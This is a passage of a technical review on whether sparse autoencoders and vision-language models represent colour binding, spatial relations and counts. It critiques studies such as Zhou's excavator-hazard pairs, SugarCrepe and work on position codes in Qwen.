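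Filus and Pokuciński found more agreement at the level of individual latents. Their score correlated with the monosemanticity score at 0.50 to 0.93 for SAEs trained on DINOv3, and at 0.22 to 0.90 for those trained on CLIP. Since both scores are higher for latents whose images have a lot in common, their agreement doesn't help distinguish a latent for red from a latent for red cars.

### Does the colour belong to the bird?

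Klotz and colleagues provide good evidence that some groups of latents respond to attributes, not just to birds that usually have them. They provide less evidence about whether an attribute is independent of the object, because CUB's attributes include a body part and every object is a bird.

The edits can rule out a goldfinch latent, but not a latent for yellow-bellied sparrows, which would activate correctly whenever an edit gave a sparrow a yellow belly. A group with separate latents for yellow on sparrows, finches and warblers could get the same perturbation score as one latent for yellow on all of them. Scores for single latents, broken down by species, would distinguish these cases. With JumpReLU SAEs, the groups responded to bird edits about equally well at all dictionary sizes, while the response of single latents declined in dictionaries with more than 512 latents. These averages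 only weakly suggest that larger dictionaries split attributes into cases, and the split could be by shade or body part as easily as by species.

Some of the matching errors are signs of separation. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents lacked the annotation but showed birds with orange undersides. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the latents capture the colour without its location. An attribute latent should behave this way, but the matching score penalises it for doing so. The researchers also suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a general latent for yellow.

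The same problem affects their check on attributes that an edit left alone. On synCUB, the groups matched to such attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases, compared with 12% for the untouched objects on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low and argue that it can't account for the high perturbation scores. That seems fair, because random switching in both directions cancels out in those scores. But with 312 attributes, 21% would mean that changing one attribute affects the groups for about 65 others. Some of this may come from unintended changes by the image generator, and some from a TopK limit, under which a newly active latent pushes out another. A general "yellow" latent would also contribute if it belonged to the groups for both "yellow belly" and "yellow throat". Giving a bird a yellow belly would then switch on both groups, and the check would count the throat as drift.

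Neither set of edited photographs tests whether the SAE records which object has which attribute. The synCUB edits target a single bird. The synCOCO photographs contain several objects, but the edits remove whole objects and never change a colour. The method could be extended to photographs of two different birds, with one edit giving the first bird a yellow belly and another giving the second bird one. If the SAE's code were the same after both edits, it would not record which bird had the yellow belly. Swapping the colours of the upper and lower parts of one bird would similarly test whether the SAE records which part has which colour, and the orange birds suggest that some latents would fail this test.

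### Synthetic data with known attributes

Synthetic data avoids annotation errors and lets every attribute vary independently. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, used it to study why SAEs break concepts into pieces. They blame the assumption that concepts in different patches are independent, which is false when one object covers many patches. An SAE that accounts for these spatial dependencies recovered synthetic concepts better than standard SAEs in 96% of comparisons on average. For patch tokens, some splitting may therefore come from ignoring neighbouring patches as well as from the sparsity penalty. The comparison measured how well SAEs recover concepts in general and did not specifically test colours that appear on different objects.

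The clearest test in which colour is a free attribute uses handwritten digits. In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) used images that vary in six attributes, with 26 possible values in total: the digit, its colour, its stroke thickness, its scale, whether it has swellings, and whether it has fractures. They trained a small CLIP model on the images, with captions that named the digit and three of the other five attributes, chosen at random. The model's vectors have 18 dimensions, fewer than the 26 values they have to represent.

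Their SAE had 26 latents, one for each value. They fixed each latent's decoder direction to CLIP's text vector for the value's name, so the "blue" latent's direction was the vector for the word "blue". They trained only the SAE's encoder.

The latents separated the attributes well. The "swelling" latent had an AUROC close to 1 for swollen digits, about 0.5 for unrelated attributes, and close to 0 for digits without swelling. The images that most activated the "blue" latent were all blue but varied in every other attribute. Mahajan and colleagues then set the three latents for stroke thickness to zero and classified the reconstructed vectors. Accuracy fell almost to chance for thickness but changed little for the other five attributes.

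This is stronger evidence of independence than the bird photographs, because the same latent covers one attribute value across different digits, and removing an attribute leaves the others intact. It shows that a CLIP-style encoder can represent attributes in a form that 26 separate latents can capture. It doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would find those latents, since the researchers supplied the directions and the right number of them. With more latents and free decoder directions, the SAE could lower its sparsity penalty by learning a single latent for "blue seven" instead. Because each image contains only one digit, the "blue" latent also never has to indicate which of two digits is blue.

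## Tests for count and spatial relation

A single patch token can carry colour, since a patch from the middle of a yellow belly is itself yellow. No single patch shows "three" or "left of", because a count belongs to a set of objects and a relation to an ordered pair. A model has to compute both from several places in the image, and an SAE can find a latent for the result only if the model stores that result in the vector that the SAE takes as input.

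The model may never store the spatial relation between objects. The encoder can represent each object in the patch tokens at its location, and later layers can compare the locations when a question requires it. A dictionary trained on single tokens would then contain no latent for the relation, even though the tokens together determine it.

### A worker near an excavator or far from it

The most direct SAE test of a spatial relation comes from Xiaoshan Zhou's *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which investigated why vision-language models raise false alarms about excavators hitting workers. Zhou took photographs of building sites, erased all the workers, and pasted one back in, beside the excavator in one image and well away from it in another, so that both images in a pair had the same worker, machine and background. The median distance between worker and excavator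 was 0.79 times the machine's size in the near images and 2.23 times in the far ones. After a check by eye, 355 pairs remained.

Zhou trained TopK SAEs at five sites in Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one layer of the vision encoder, the projector that connects the encoder to the language model, and three layers of the language model. Each SAE had four times as many latents as its input had dimensions, with K = 32. The training set was 44,907 unlabelled photographs, mostly everyday scenes from COCO. The SAEs explained 80 to 84% of the variance. Zhou ranked the latents by AUROC on some of the labelled images and tested the top-ranked ones on the rest.

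| Label | Site | Best single latent | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | projector | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Excavator present | vision layer 27 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far | language layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.824 |

The object latents also do worse than their probes, but they achieve roughly two-thirds of the probes' advantage over guessing, compared with about 15% for the best relation latent. The comparison is a little uneven because the object probes used photographs from several collections, whose differences in style may have helped the probes. Even so, the SAE clearly has nothing like a general "near" latent for these scenes.

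Zhou concludes that many units encode the relation together, in "a distributed population code". That may well be right, but several other explanations fit a score of 0.548.

One possibility is that the relation is split across several latents. Suppose a latent fires only for a worker beside a yellow excavator seen from the left, and never for a distant worker. If a tenth of the near images look like that, its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55. A latent that is never wrong when it fires would then score about the same as the one in the table, and ten such latents could together cover the relation. Testing groups of latents joined by OR, as Klotz and colleagues did for the bird attributes, would reveal this.

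AUROC also compares images from different building sites, because it checks every near image against every far image. A latent that always rises when the worker moves closer can still score badly if its level varies more from site to site than with the worker's distance. Qwen's own hazard score, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.681 but was higher for the near image in 79% of pairs. Comparing each latent's activation within pairs would be a fairer test.

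Only 723 of the 10,013 construction photographs had annotations for both a worker and an excavator, so the relation was probably rare in the training set, and a latent for a rare feature does little to reduce an SAE's training loss. The probes used one vector per image, averaged over all tokens. If the SAEs were also trained on one vector per image, the one at language layer 21 had about three training vectors for each of its roughly 14,000 latents. Zhou also used only one dictionary size and one sparsity limit, and both can change which latents an SAE learns.

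Finally, the SAE may have lost the relation. It leaves 16 to 20% of the variance unexplained, and moving one small figure changes little of the picture, so the difference between near and far could easily be in the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. A probe trained on all the latents at once would help settle this. If it scored about 0.82, the latents would carry the relation jointly, as Zhou believes, or in narrow pieces. If it scored about 0.5, the SAE would probably have discarded it.

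### Does the model use the relation?

Zhou asked each model whether the worker was close enough to the excavator to be in danger, and allowed only the answers "HAZARD" and "SAFE". Qwen answered "HAZARD" for about three-quarters of the far images, and InternVL3.5-8B, the other model tested, gave that answer for all of them. Yet linear probes separated near from far images with an AUROC of 0.824 in Qwen and 0.913 in InternVL, compared with 0.681 and 0.633 for the models' hazard scores.

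A worker's presence affected Qwen's answers more than the worker's position did. Adding a distant worker to an empty site raised Qwen's hazard score by 1.48, and moving the worker next to the machine raised it by another 0.62. With no worker in the picture, the share of "HAZARD" answers fell to 11%. The model therefore seems to encode more about the spatial relation between worker and machine than it uses.

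Zhou tested this by steering Qwen away from "HAZARD" only when the probe indicated a distant worker. Qwen then correctly cleared 58% of the far images, compared with 36% when the threshold was changed instead to give the same detection rate for real hazards. Steering on every image did almost no better than changing the threshold. The relation was therefore available in a form that could improve Qwen's answers, but an external probe had to supply it.

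This evidence comes from images with workers pasted in, and the result didn't carry over to ordinary photographs. On 140 unedited photographs that all contained a worker and an excavator, the relation probe's AUROC was 0.521. Zhou points out that these photographs have several workers, varied viewpoints and partly hidden figures, and that their labels reflect human judgement of the excavator's reach instead of distance in the image.

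The probe may also have learned the worker's position in the frame, which is a property of one object, rather than the relation between the worker and the excavator. Zhou kept the worker at roughly the same height in both images of a pair, so vertical position can't be the main cue, but horizontal position still changed. A worker who is far from a large machine is probably close to the edge of the frame. Pairs in which the excavator moves and the worker stays put would separate these explanations.

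### How encoders tell left from right

A relation can also reach a summary token without having a unit of its own. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained tiny CLIP-style models on images made of ten pixels in a row. Each object was one pixel labelled with a number, and a typical caption was "17 is on the left of 19". When training included enough different labels, the models picked the right caption for pairs of objects they had never seen together. Training on more varied positions made little difference.

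To find out how this worked, they cut the vision encoder down to one layer. The summary token collects information from the pixels through several attention heads, each of which gives every pixel a weight. One term in that weight combines the content of the summary token with the position of the pixel. In one head this term rose steadily from left to right, so the head gave more weight to whichever object was on the right. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the head adds

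$$0.2\,\mathbf a+0.8\,\mathbf b\quad(a\text{ left of }b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.8\,\mathbf a+0.2\,\mathbf b\quad(b\text{ left of }a).$$

The head makes one object more prominent than the other, so the two scenes have different vectors. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the term, accuracy fell to about 50%. The model could still identify the two objects but not their order.

The other heads favoured the object on the left, and each head writes its result through its own matrix. The summary token therefore resembles the slot code described earlier, with one slot mostly for the right-hand object and another mostly for the left. An SAE trained on it would be more likely to find features for "17 on the right" and "19 on the left" than one for "left of". That would be a fairly orderly version of the distributed code Xiaoshan Zhou proposes. The same mechanism appeared in 4-by-4 images and in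 images with three objects, but nobody has yet shown that large encoders trained on photographs work this way.

Tests of ten public encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2, suggest that they often don't preserve the order of two objects. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and moved them around a common centre in quarter turns, so that one was in turn right of, below, left of and above the other. The left and right versions differ only in which object is in which position, so they are a swap pair for the relation.

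The first test used the pooled vector, the single vector per image that these models compare with captions. A linear classifier using this vector could tell side-by-side scenes from vertical ones at least 99.8% of the time. It identified which object was on the left only 46 to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and non-linear classifiers did hardly better. The pooled vector therefore encodes something like "side by side", but in nine of the ten encoders the classifiers could not recover which object was on which side.

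The patch tokens did preserve it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou read the order from them with a formula that has no trained parameters. Let **p**ⱼ be the vector for patch *j*, in the same space as the text vectors, and let *x*ⱼ be its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Apart from a scaling step, the method computes

$$\mathbf X=\frac1N\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf p_j,\qquad \text{score}(\text{dog left of sofa})=\mathbf X\cdot(\mathbf t_{\text{sofa}}-\mathbf t_{\text{dog}}),$$

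where **t** is the text vector for an object's name. Sofa-like patches on the right raise the score, and so do dog-like patches on the left, because the negative position and the minus sign cancel. Together with its vertical counterpart, this formula identified the correct one of the four relations 81 to 99% of the time. A classifier on the pooled vector managed 48 to 51%, which is what one would expect from knowing the axis and guessing the order.

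The formula uses only the objects' identities and positions, so the same calculation should work with an SAE's latents. It would compare the average position of a "dog" latent's activation with that of a "sofa" latent's. A patch-level dictionary could therefore preserve the relation completely without a latent for "left of".

The pooled vector did better on WhatsUp, where the photographs show two objects on an uncluttered background. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the part of the vector that changes sign when the image is mirrored, and a probe on that part distinguished left from right 77 to 99% of the time. CLIP-style matching with captions stayed at chance, however, and a search through a million captions found wording that recovered the information in only one of the ten encoders. The pooled vector may have done better here than on the cut-out scenes partly because only one object moves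 in each WhatsUp pair, so the side of the frame it occupies could be enough to determine the answer. In more cluttered photographs from another collection, probes on the pooled vector were near chance again, at 48 to 54%, while the patch formula reached 72 to 75%.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found a similar contrast with vehicle lights. Probes that used an encoder's activations averaged over the whole image could hardly determine how the active and inactive blinkers were arranged. On another spatial question, probes that kept separate averages for different regions were almost perfect at short distances.

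### Count, area and summed activation

Tests for count have an extra difficulty because many other things also increase with the number of objects. Neuroscientists looking for number cells have faced the same problem. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity to number, where the response changes as the number changes, from specificity, where the response doesn't depend on anything else, and a latent for "three" needs both.

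The table compares such a latent with three others that could be mistaken for it. All the small objects are the same size, each large cup has twice the area of a small object, and the crowded cups are packed into half the usual space. Each row gives the response relative to that for the first picture.

| What the latent responds to | 3 small cups | 3 large cups | 3 small cups, crowded | 6 small cups | 3 small dogs |
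|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total area | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Summed "cup" activation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Summed activation is a particular risk for anyone who averages patch tokens. Suppose *n* identical dots each cover *k* of an image's *N* patches, and ignore any mixing between patches. If a dot patch has the vector **d** and a background patch has **g**, the average is

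$$\bar{\mathbf p}=\mathbf g+\frac{nk}{N}\,(\mathbf d-\mathbf g).$$

The average moves along a straight line as dots are added, so a probe can recover *n* even though the encoder has not counted the dots. In an SAE trained on these averages, the strength of a single "dot" latent could give an accurate count, but doubling the size of the dots would double that count.

Earlier work on individual neurons tried to rule out such cues. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examines a study by Nasr and colleagues, who showed dot patterns to a network trained to recognise objects. One set of patterns kept total area and density constant, and another used various shapes spread over an equal area. Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between sets of patterns. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units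 qualified, and each had a preferred number. But the absence of a significant difference between sets does not prove independence, and with few images, a unit that responds to area could easily pass.

*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces what is probably the most careful set of test images for vision-language models. The set has 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. In the baseline condition, every object is the same size, so total area increases with number. Another condition fixes the total area, and a third fixes the outline of the region that contains the objects. Further conditions remove texture, shape and colour.

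Fixing the total area removes area as a cue to number but makes object size a cue instead. A single object now measures 500 by 500 pixels, while each of a hundred objects measures 50 by 50. It is reasonable to label a latent "number" only if it behaves the same way in this condition and the baseline.

The four strongest of the seven models were right 78% of the time in the baseline and 79% with the total area fixed, so they don't rely only on total area. Accuracy in the three weakest rose from 20% to 32%, perhaps because they used the size of the objects. Packing the objects into a region with a fixed outline didn't significantly change either group's accuracy.

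Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer. The average of the patch tokens predicted the number from early in the vision encoder, while the summary token did so only in deeper layers. The strong and weak models differed mainly in the language model. But the researchers trained these probes on dots of a fixed size, so the total area grew with the number, as in the formula above. The probes therefore show that the vectors contain something that varies with number, which could be total area rather than a number code. Training a probe on fixed-size dots and testing it on pictures with a fixed total area would help distinguish the two.

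*Counting Circuits* (2026) mapped the internal states of a vision-language model in two dimensions and found separate clusters for one, two, three and four dots, with increasing overlap for larger numbers. This would be expected if the model had latents for "two" and "three", but it doesn't show that the states would stay the same if the dots were replaced by cups or dogs.

No SAE study of a vision-language model appears to have isolated count. The closest published example is Papadimitriou and colleagues' "two women" latent, which combines a number with a kind of object. Fu and colleagues' pictures would suit a proper search for count latents. A latent for "three" should respond equally to three apples and three butterflies, in both the fixed-size and fixed-area conditions, and not to two or four of either. Testing binding would require new pictures with two kinds of object, since each of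 theirs has only one.

### Latents selected by type of question

The experiment that comes closest to intervening on count or relation latents used Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Yunpeng Zhou (2026) drew coloured shapes on a 4-by-4 grid and wrote seven types of question about them, including counting questions such as "How many navy triangles are there?" and spatial questions such as whether a red circle was to the left of a blue square. Zhou applied an SAE with 32,768 latents to the activations at layer 21 of the language model.

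The experiment selected latents that were more active for one type of question than for the others. A latent selected for counting should be active whether the answer is two or five. A latent specific to the number three would probably not be selected, because it would be inactive for most counting questions.

The selected latents affect the model's answers. Setting them to zero on the image tokens changed the answer in 57% of test cases. Doubling their activation changed 11% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, from 70.8%. These figures combine different types of question, so they don't show whether any latent affects answers about counts or relations in particular.

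Yunpeng Zhou then combined this set with latents that distinguish reasoning from plain captioning. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which the paper attributes to interference between the two sets. The experiment multiplied the activations by 2 for the single set but by 0.5 for the combined one, to keep the overall size of the change equal. According to the paper's formula, a factor of 0.5 weakens the latents, so a simpler possibility is that accuracy dropped because the model lost useful information. However, the formula may not describe every run, since accuracy fell by 16 points at layer 10 with a factor of 1, which should have changed nothing.

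SAEs have produced more specific spatial latents in text-only language models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found latents that responded to particular axes or compass directions. Removing the most important ones lowered accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on questions about following a series of movements. Accuracy on the orientation questions was at most 28% before the removal, so the 29% must be a relative drop, of about eight percentage points. In text, a latent that responds to the word "left" or "north" can also look like a latent for the relation. A photograph of a dog beside a sofa contains no such word, so a model has to work out the relation from the positions of the two objects.

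## How vision-language models fail on scenes with several objects

If a model represents attributes and objects but does not reliably record which belongs to which, it should sometimes report a yellow cube when shown a red cube and a yellow sphere, but hardly ever a blue cube. It should make more of these mistakes when many objects share colours and shapes, and almost none when a single feature is enough to answer the question. Researchers have found much of this pattern, first in CLIP-type models, which match pictures to captions, and later in models that generate text. The part of the model responsible is harder to identify.

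### Captions made of the same words

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to pick the correct label out of five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the main test set, CLIP was right 92% of the time for pictures with one object and 31% for pictures with two.

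One of their items shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the correct label is "red cube". The five labels compare with the picture like this:

| Label | Words that fit something in the picture | Words that fit nothing |
|---|---|---|
| red cube (correct) | red, cube | none |
| red sphere | red, sphere | none |
| yellow cube | yellow, cube | none |
| blue sphere | sphere | blue |
| red cylinder | red | cylinder |

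A model that only checked each word separately would reject the last two labels and guess among the other three. It would be right a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's accuracy of 31%. CLIP's errors also fit this explanation. Only the colour was wrong in 53% of them, only the shape in 45%, and both in fewer than 2%.

Training on such pictures didn't fix the problem. After fine-tuning on 14 of the 24 colour-shape combinations, CLIP reached 87% accuracy on those 14 but 0.25% on the eight in the test set, far below chance. "Red cube" was one of the eight, while "red sphere" and "yellow cube" were training labels. The model had probably learned which labels tend to be correct instead of how to pair colours with shapes.

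The original CLIP scored 0% on spatial relations, but this score exaggerates the failure because every picture in that test set showed a cylinder in front of a cube. CLIP always chose a label that named the right objects but described the opposite arrangement. A fixed preference for certain wordings would be enough to produce this result.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on photographs. Their benchmark, ARO, includes 28,748 items in which a model chooses between a correct caption and one with two attributes swapped. For example, if the photograph shows a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption describes an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, another model of the period, reached 88%, so not all models at the time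 had this weakness.

They also showed why standard tests had missed it. In a retrieval test, a model has to pick out an image's caption from thousands of others. Most models did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every image into pieces and rearranged them. Few of the other captions mention the same things, so a model can usually find the right one just by knowing what is in the image. CLIP is trained on a similar retrieval task, which fits Lo's result that ignoring the pairing does little harm when swapped captions are rare.

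### Benchmarks that text alone could solve

A caption about an open cat is odd whatever the picture shows, so a model can reject it without seeing the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well two text models could pick the correct caption from the wording alone. One model rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. These text models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

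Their replacement benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that ChatGPT wrote to sound natural. People removed any that were true of the image. The researchers then discarded items until the two text models did no better than chance. The table shows results for the Large version of OpenAI's CLIP; guessing would score 50%.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|
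| One object replaced | 94% | 100% |
| One attribute replaced | 79% | 99% |
| One relation replaced | 65% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 60% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 62% | 100% |

A caption with a replaced object or attribute usually mentions something that isn't in the picture, so a model can reject it by detecting what is there. Swapping attributes between objects leaves the list of contents unchanged, so the model has to match each attribute to its object. CLIP's drop from 79% to 62% is therefore roughly the difference between detecting attributes and binding them to objects. None of the 17 models exceeded 75% on swapped attributes.

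SugarCrepe also showed that a popular remedy, training CLIP on captions with swapped words, had improved scores mostly by teaching the model to spot odd sentences. On the older kind of swapped captions, a model trained this way scored 94%, compared with 69% for a CLIP model fine-tuned without swapped captions. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the scores were 76% and 71%.

Newer CLIP-type models do better. In *ABE-CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from FG-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to match image regions with phrases, which scored 71% on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes. They raised the score to 82% without further training, though they chose one setting by its results on the benchmarks. Their method compares each word with the five image patches most similar to it, and shifts each object's text vector towards its own attribute and away from the other object's. With the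 same method, the original CLIP scored only 65%.

Comparing words with patches added only 0.15 percentage points on this test, and changing the text vectors added another 5.7. Some of FG-CLIP's mistakes with swapped captions therefore seem to come from its text vectors, with "red" in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" able to match the cylinder's patches.

### Crowded scenes in models that write

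Models such as GPT-4o don't have to match a caption with a single vector for the whole scene. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether four leading models of the time (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) still mix up objects. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores don't show what the best systems could do in late 2026, and the pattern of errors is more useful here than their number.

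The clearest pattern came from visual search, a task that Treisman had made standard in psychology. All four models were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, with up to 50 distractors. In a harder version, where they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects increased.

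A model would show this pattern if it had only a list of the attributes present in the image. In the easy version, "green" is on the list only if the target is there. In the hard version, the list is "red, green, L, T" whether or not there is a green L. The number of objects alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both versions. An SAE with perfect attribute latents but no information about location would also succeed on the easy version and fail on the hard one.

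The researchers also asked for descriptions of scenes with 8 to 15 objects. To measure the risk of confusion, they counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The green triangle shares its colour with one object and its shape with another, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

$$\sum_i (c_i-1)(s_i-1),$$

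where *c*ᵢ is the number of objects with object *i*'s colour and *s*ᵢ the number with its shape. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets. Nine objects that all differ in both colour and shape form none.

The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects, as they would if they were recombining features. However, the researchers varied the triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene used, so scenes with many triplets were also more repetitive. In a repetitive scene, a model might lose track of the objects and skip one without mispairing any features.

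Counting accuracy was high for up to about five objects and fell sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects. But a model can't pair a colour with the wrong shape in an image of ten identical red squares, so the difficulty there is more likely to be keeping track of which squares it has already counted.

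In the last task, a visual analogy, the models had to choose which of two pairs of shapes had the same relations as a given pair, for example "same shape, different colour". The researchers showed the pairs either all in one image or each in its own image.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Listing all features, one image | Listing all features, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
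| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4v did better on both tasks with separate images, so at least some of its wrong analogies probably came from misreading objects. Misreading doesn't explain Gemini's wrong analogies, because it listed every colour and shape correctly and still scored barely above chance on the analogy task. Claude made no mistakes on either task, so at least one 2024 model could already handle six objects in one picture.

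### Do overlapping codes cause the errors?

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of commercial models, so research on why models fail uses smaller open models. Haputhanthri and Campbell examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B using pictures of single letters in four colours and four shapes, with each of the 16 combinations placed at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the vectors of the patch containing the letter, then measured how similar the 16 averages were to one another.

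If colour and shape have separate codes that are added together, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T and to a blue L, and less similar to a blue T. If every combination has its own code, a red L should be no more similar to a red T than to a blue T. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

A purely additive code would also score about 0.63, so Qwen's score does not by itself show that its code is partly conjunctive. The two ideal patterns are correlated because both make each combination most similar to itself. With similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for two, one and no shared features, their correlation is 0.63. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, two other open models, also fitted the additive pattern better than the conjunctive one, though less closely than Qwen did (0.83 and 0.62).

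An SAE trained on these vectors might still learn latents for combinations of features, since sparsity can favour such latents even when the encoder's code is an exact sum of the individual features.

To connect overlapping codes with binding errors, Haputhanthri and Campbell measured Qwen's attention during visual search for a target among 50 objects. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape, and a third neither. Attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. They conclude that interference between the codes causes the errors.

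The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment doesn't prove it. Checking the green letters and the Ts first is a sensible way to find a green T, so attention to similar objects could be part of a good search. To prove the conclusion, researchers would have to change the overlap, for example by editing the vectors so that red Ts and green Ts had less in common, and then see whether the errors stopped.

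### Finding an object by its position

Even if many objects share the same colour and shape codes, a model can tell them apart by their positions. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They gave the model a picture and a caption that described all but one of the objects in the picture, and the model had to describe the remaining object.

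Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to complete the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The vector at the last word first reflects the position of the missing object, most clearly around layer 19. In later layers it reflects that object's colour and shape. The model seems to identify the object's position first and then use it to retrieve the colour and shape.

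Assouel and colleagues tested this by transplanting the output of single attention heads from a second picture into the model's processing of the original. The second picture contained the same objects with their positions swapped, so its missing blue circle was on the left. If a head carries only the position, the transplant should make the model answer "red", the colour of the object on the left in the original picture. If it carries the colour, the answer should stay "blue", because the missing object was blue in both pictures. Transplanting the output of heads in layers 18 to 21 changed the answer to "red". In a separate test, they found the heads that retrieve colours, mostly in layers 21 to 27.

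Another experiment changed the image side. Attention works by comparing a query from one token with a key from every other token, and a token whose key matches gets more weight. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures, so that the colours and shapes of individual objects largely cancelled out. They then added this difference to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from the other's:

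$$K_A' = K_A + D_{A\to B},\qquad K_B' = K_B - D_{A\to B}.$$

After the intervention, the model gave the colour of the shape at B when asked for the colour of the shape at A. The intervention was 93 to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, where the colour-fetching heads are, and much less effective in earlier layers. This is strong evidence that the model matches each colour to its shape using a position code that is largely independent of what the object looks like.

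The position code also helps to explain the errors. When objects shared features, the code was weaker and accuracy was lower. In the table, "shared" scenes combine three colours with three shapes or four colours with four shapes. Objects in "distinct" scenes share few or no features.

| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, position code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
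| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the vector at the last word in layer 18 with an average from distinct scenes in which the missing object was in the same place. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It was a lot of help, because the researchers had to know where the missing object was, and the new vector in effect gave the model that location. The remaining loss suggests that the model also makes mistakes when it reads the features at the right place. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the position code.

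### Pointing at one object at a time

A model can also write down the position of each object. The open Molmo models learned from their training data to "point", or give each object's coordinates in the answer before the total. Haputhanthri and Campbell found that as Molmo-7B wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the object at that location, although its training had not directly rewarded this. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. The effect was concentrated in a few attention heads in layer 19.

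The order in which the model searches shows that it keeps some record of its progress. When the researchers made it jump ahead to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they sent it back to an earlier object, it went on to objects it had not yet counted instead of starting again from that point.

They then fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to give each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In training, the search pictures held at most one target, and both versions became nearly perfect at finding it. With more targets, and with colour-shape combinations that had not been targets in training, only the version that gave coordinates still did well. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to search.

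The pointing version also did better at counting, but the evidence is less clear. After training on pictures with at most ten objects, it could count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger numbers. The direct version's training included no answers above ten, so it may have failed partly because it had learned not to give one. Pointing also helped with larger counts on photographs, but both versions had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on.

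The extra text alone does not explain the benefit. The researchers also had the model write dots instead of coordinates, or describe each object before locating it. Accuracy was highest when the coordinates came immediately before the description. This order makes sense if the coordinates direct attention to one object, whose colour and shape the model then reads together. Each step deals with one place, so a shared code for "red" does no harm as long as the model excludes the other objects from that step. After the training, Qwen also attended more to the target and much less to the distractors.

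### Where a wrong answer comes from

An SAE describes the vectors at one point in a model, and a wrong answer can arise before or after that point. The encoder may have lost the pairing. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests, for example, the pooled vectors had mostly lost the left-right order of two cut-out objects. The image vector may also contain the pairing in a form that does not match the caption, as *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* found for CLIP. Or the language model may fail to use information it receives, as Qwen did with the distance between the worker and the excavator.

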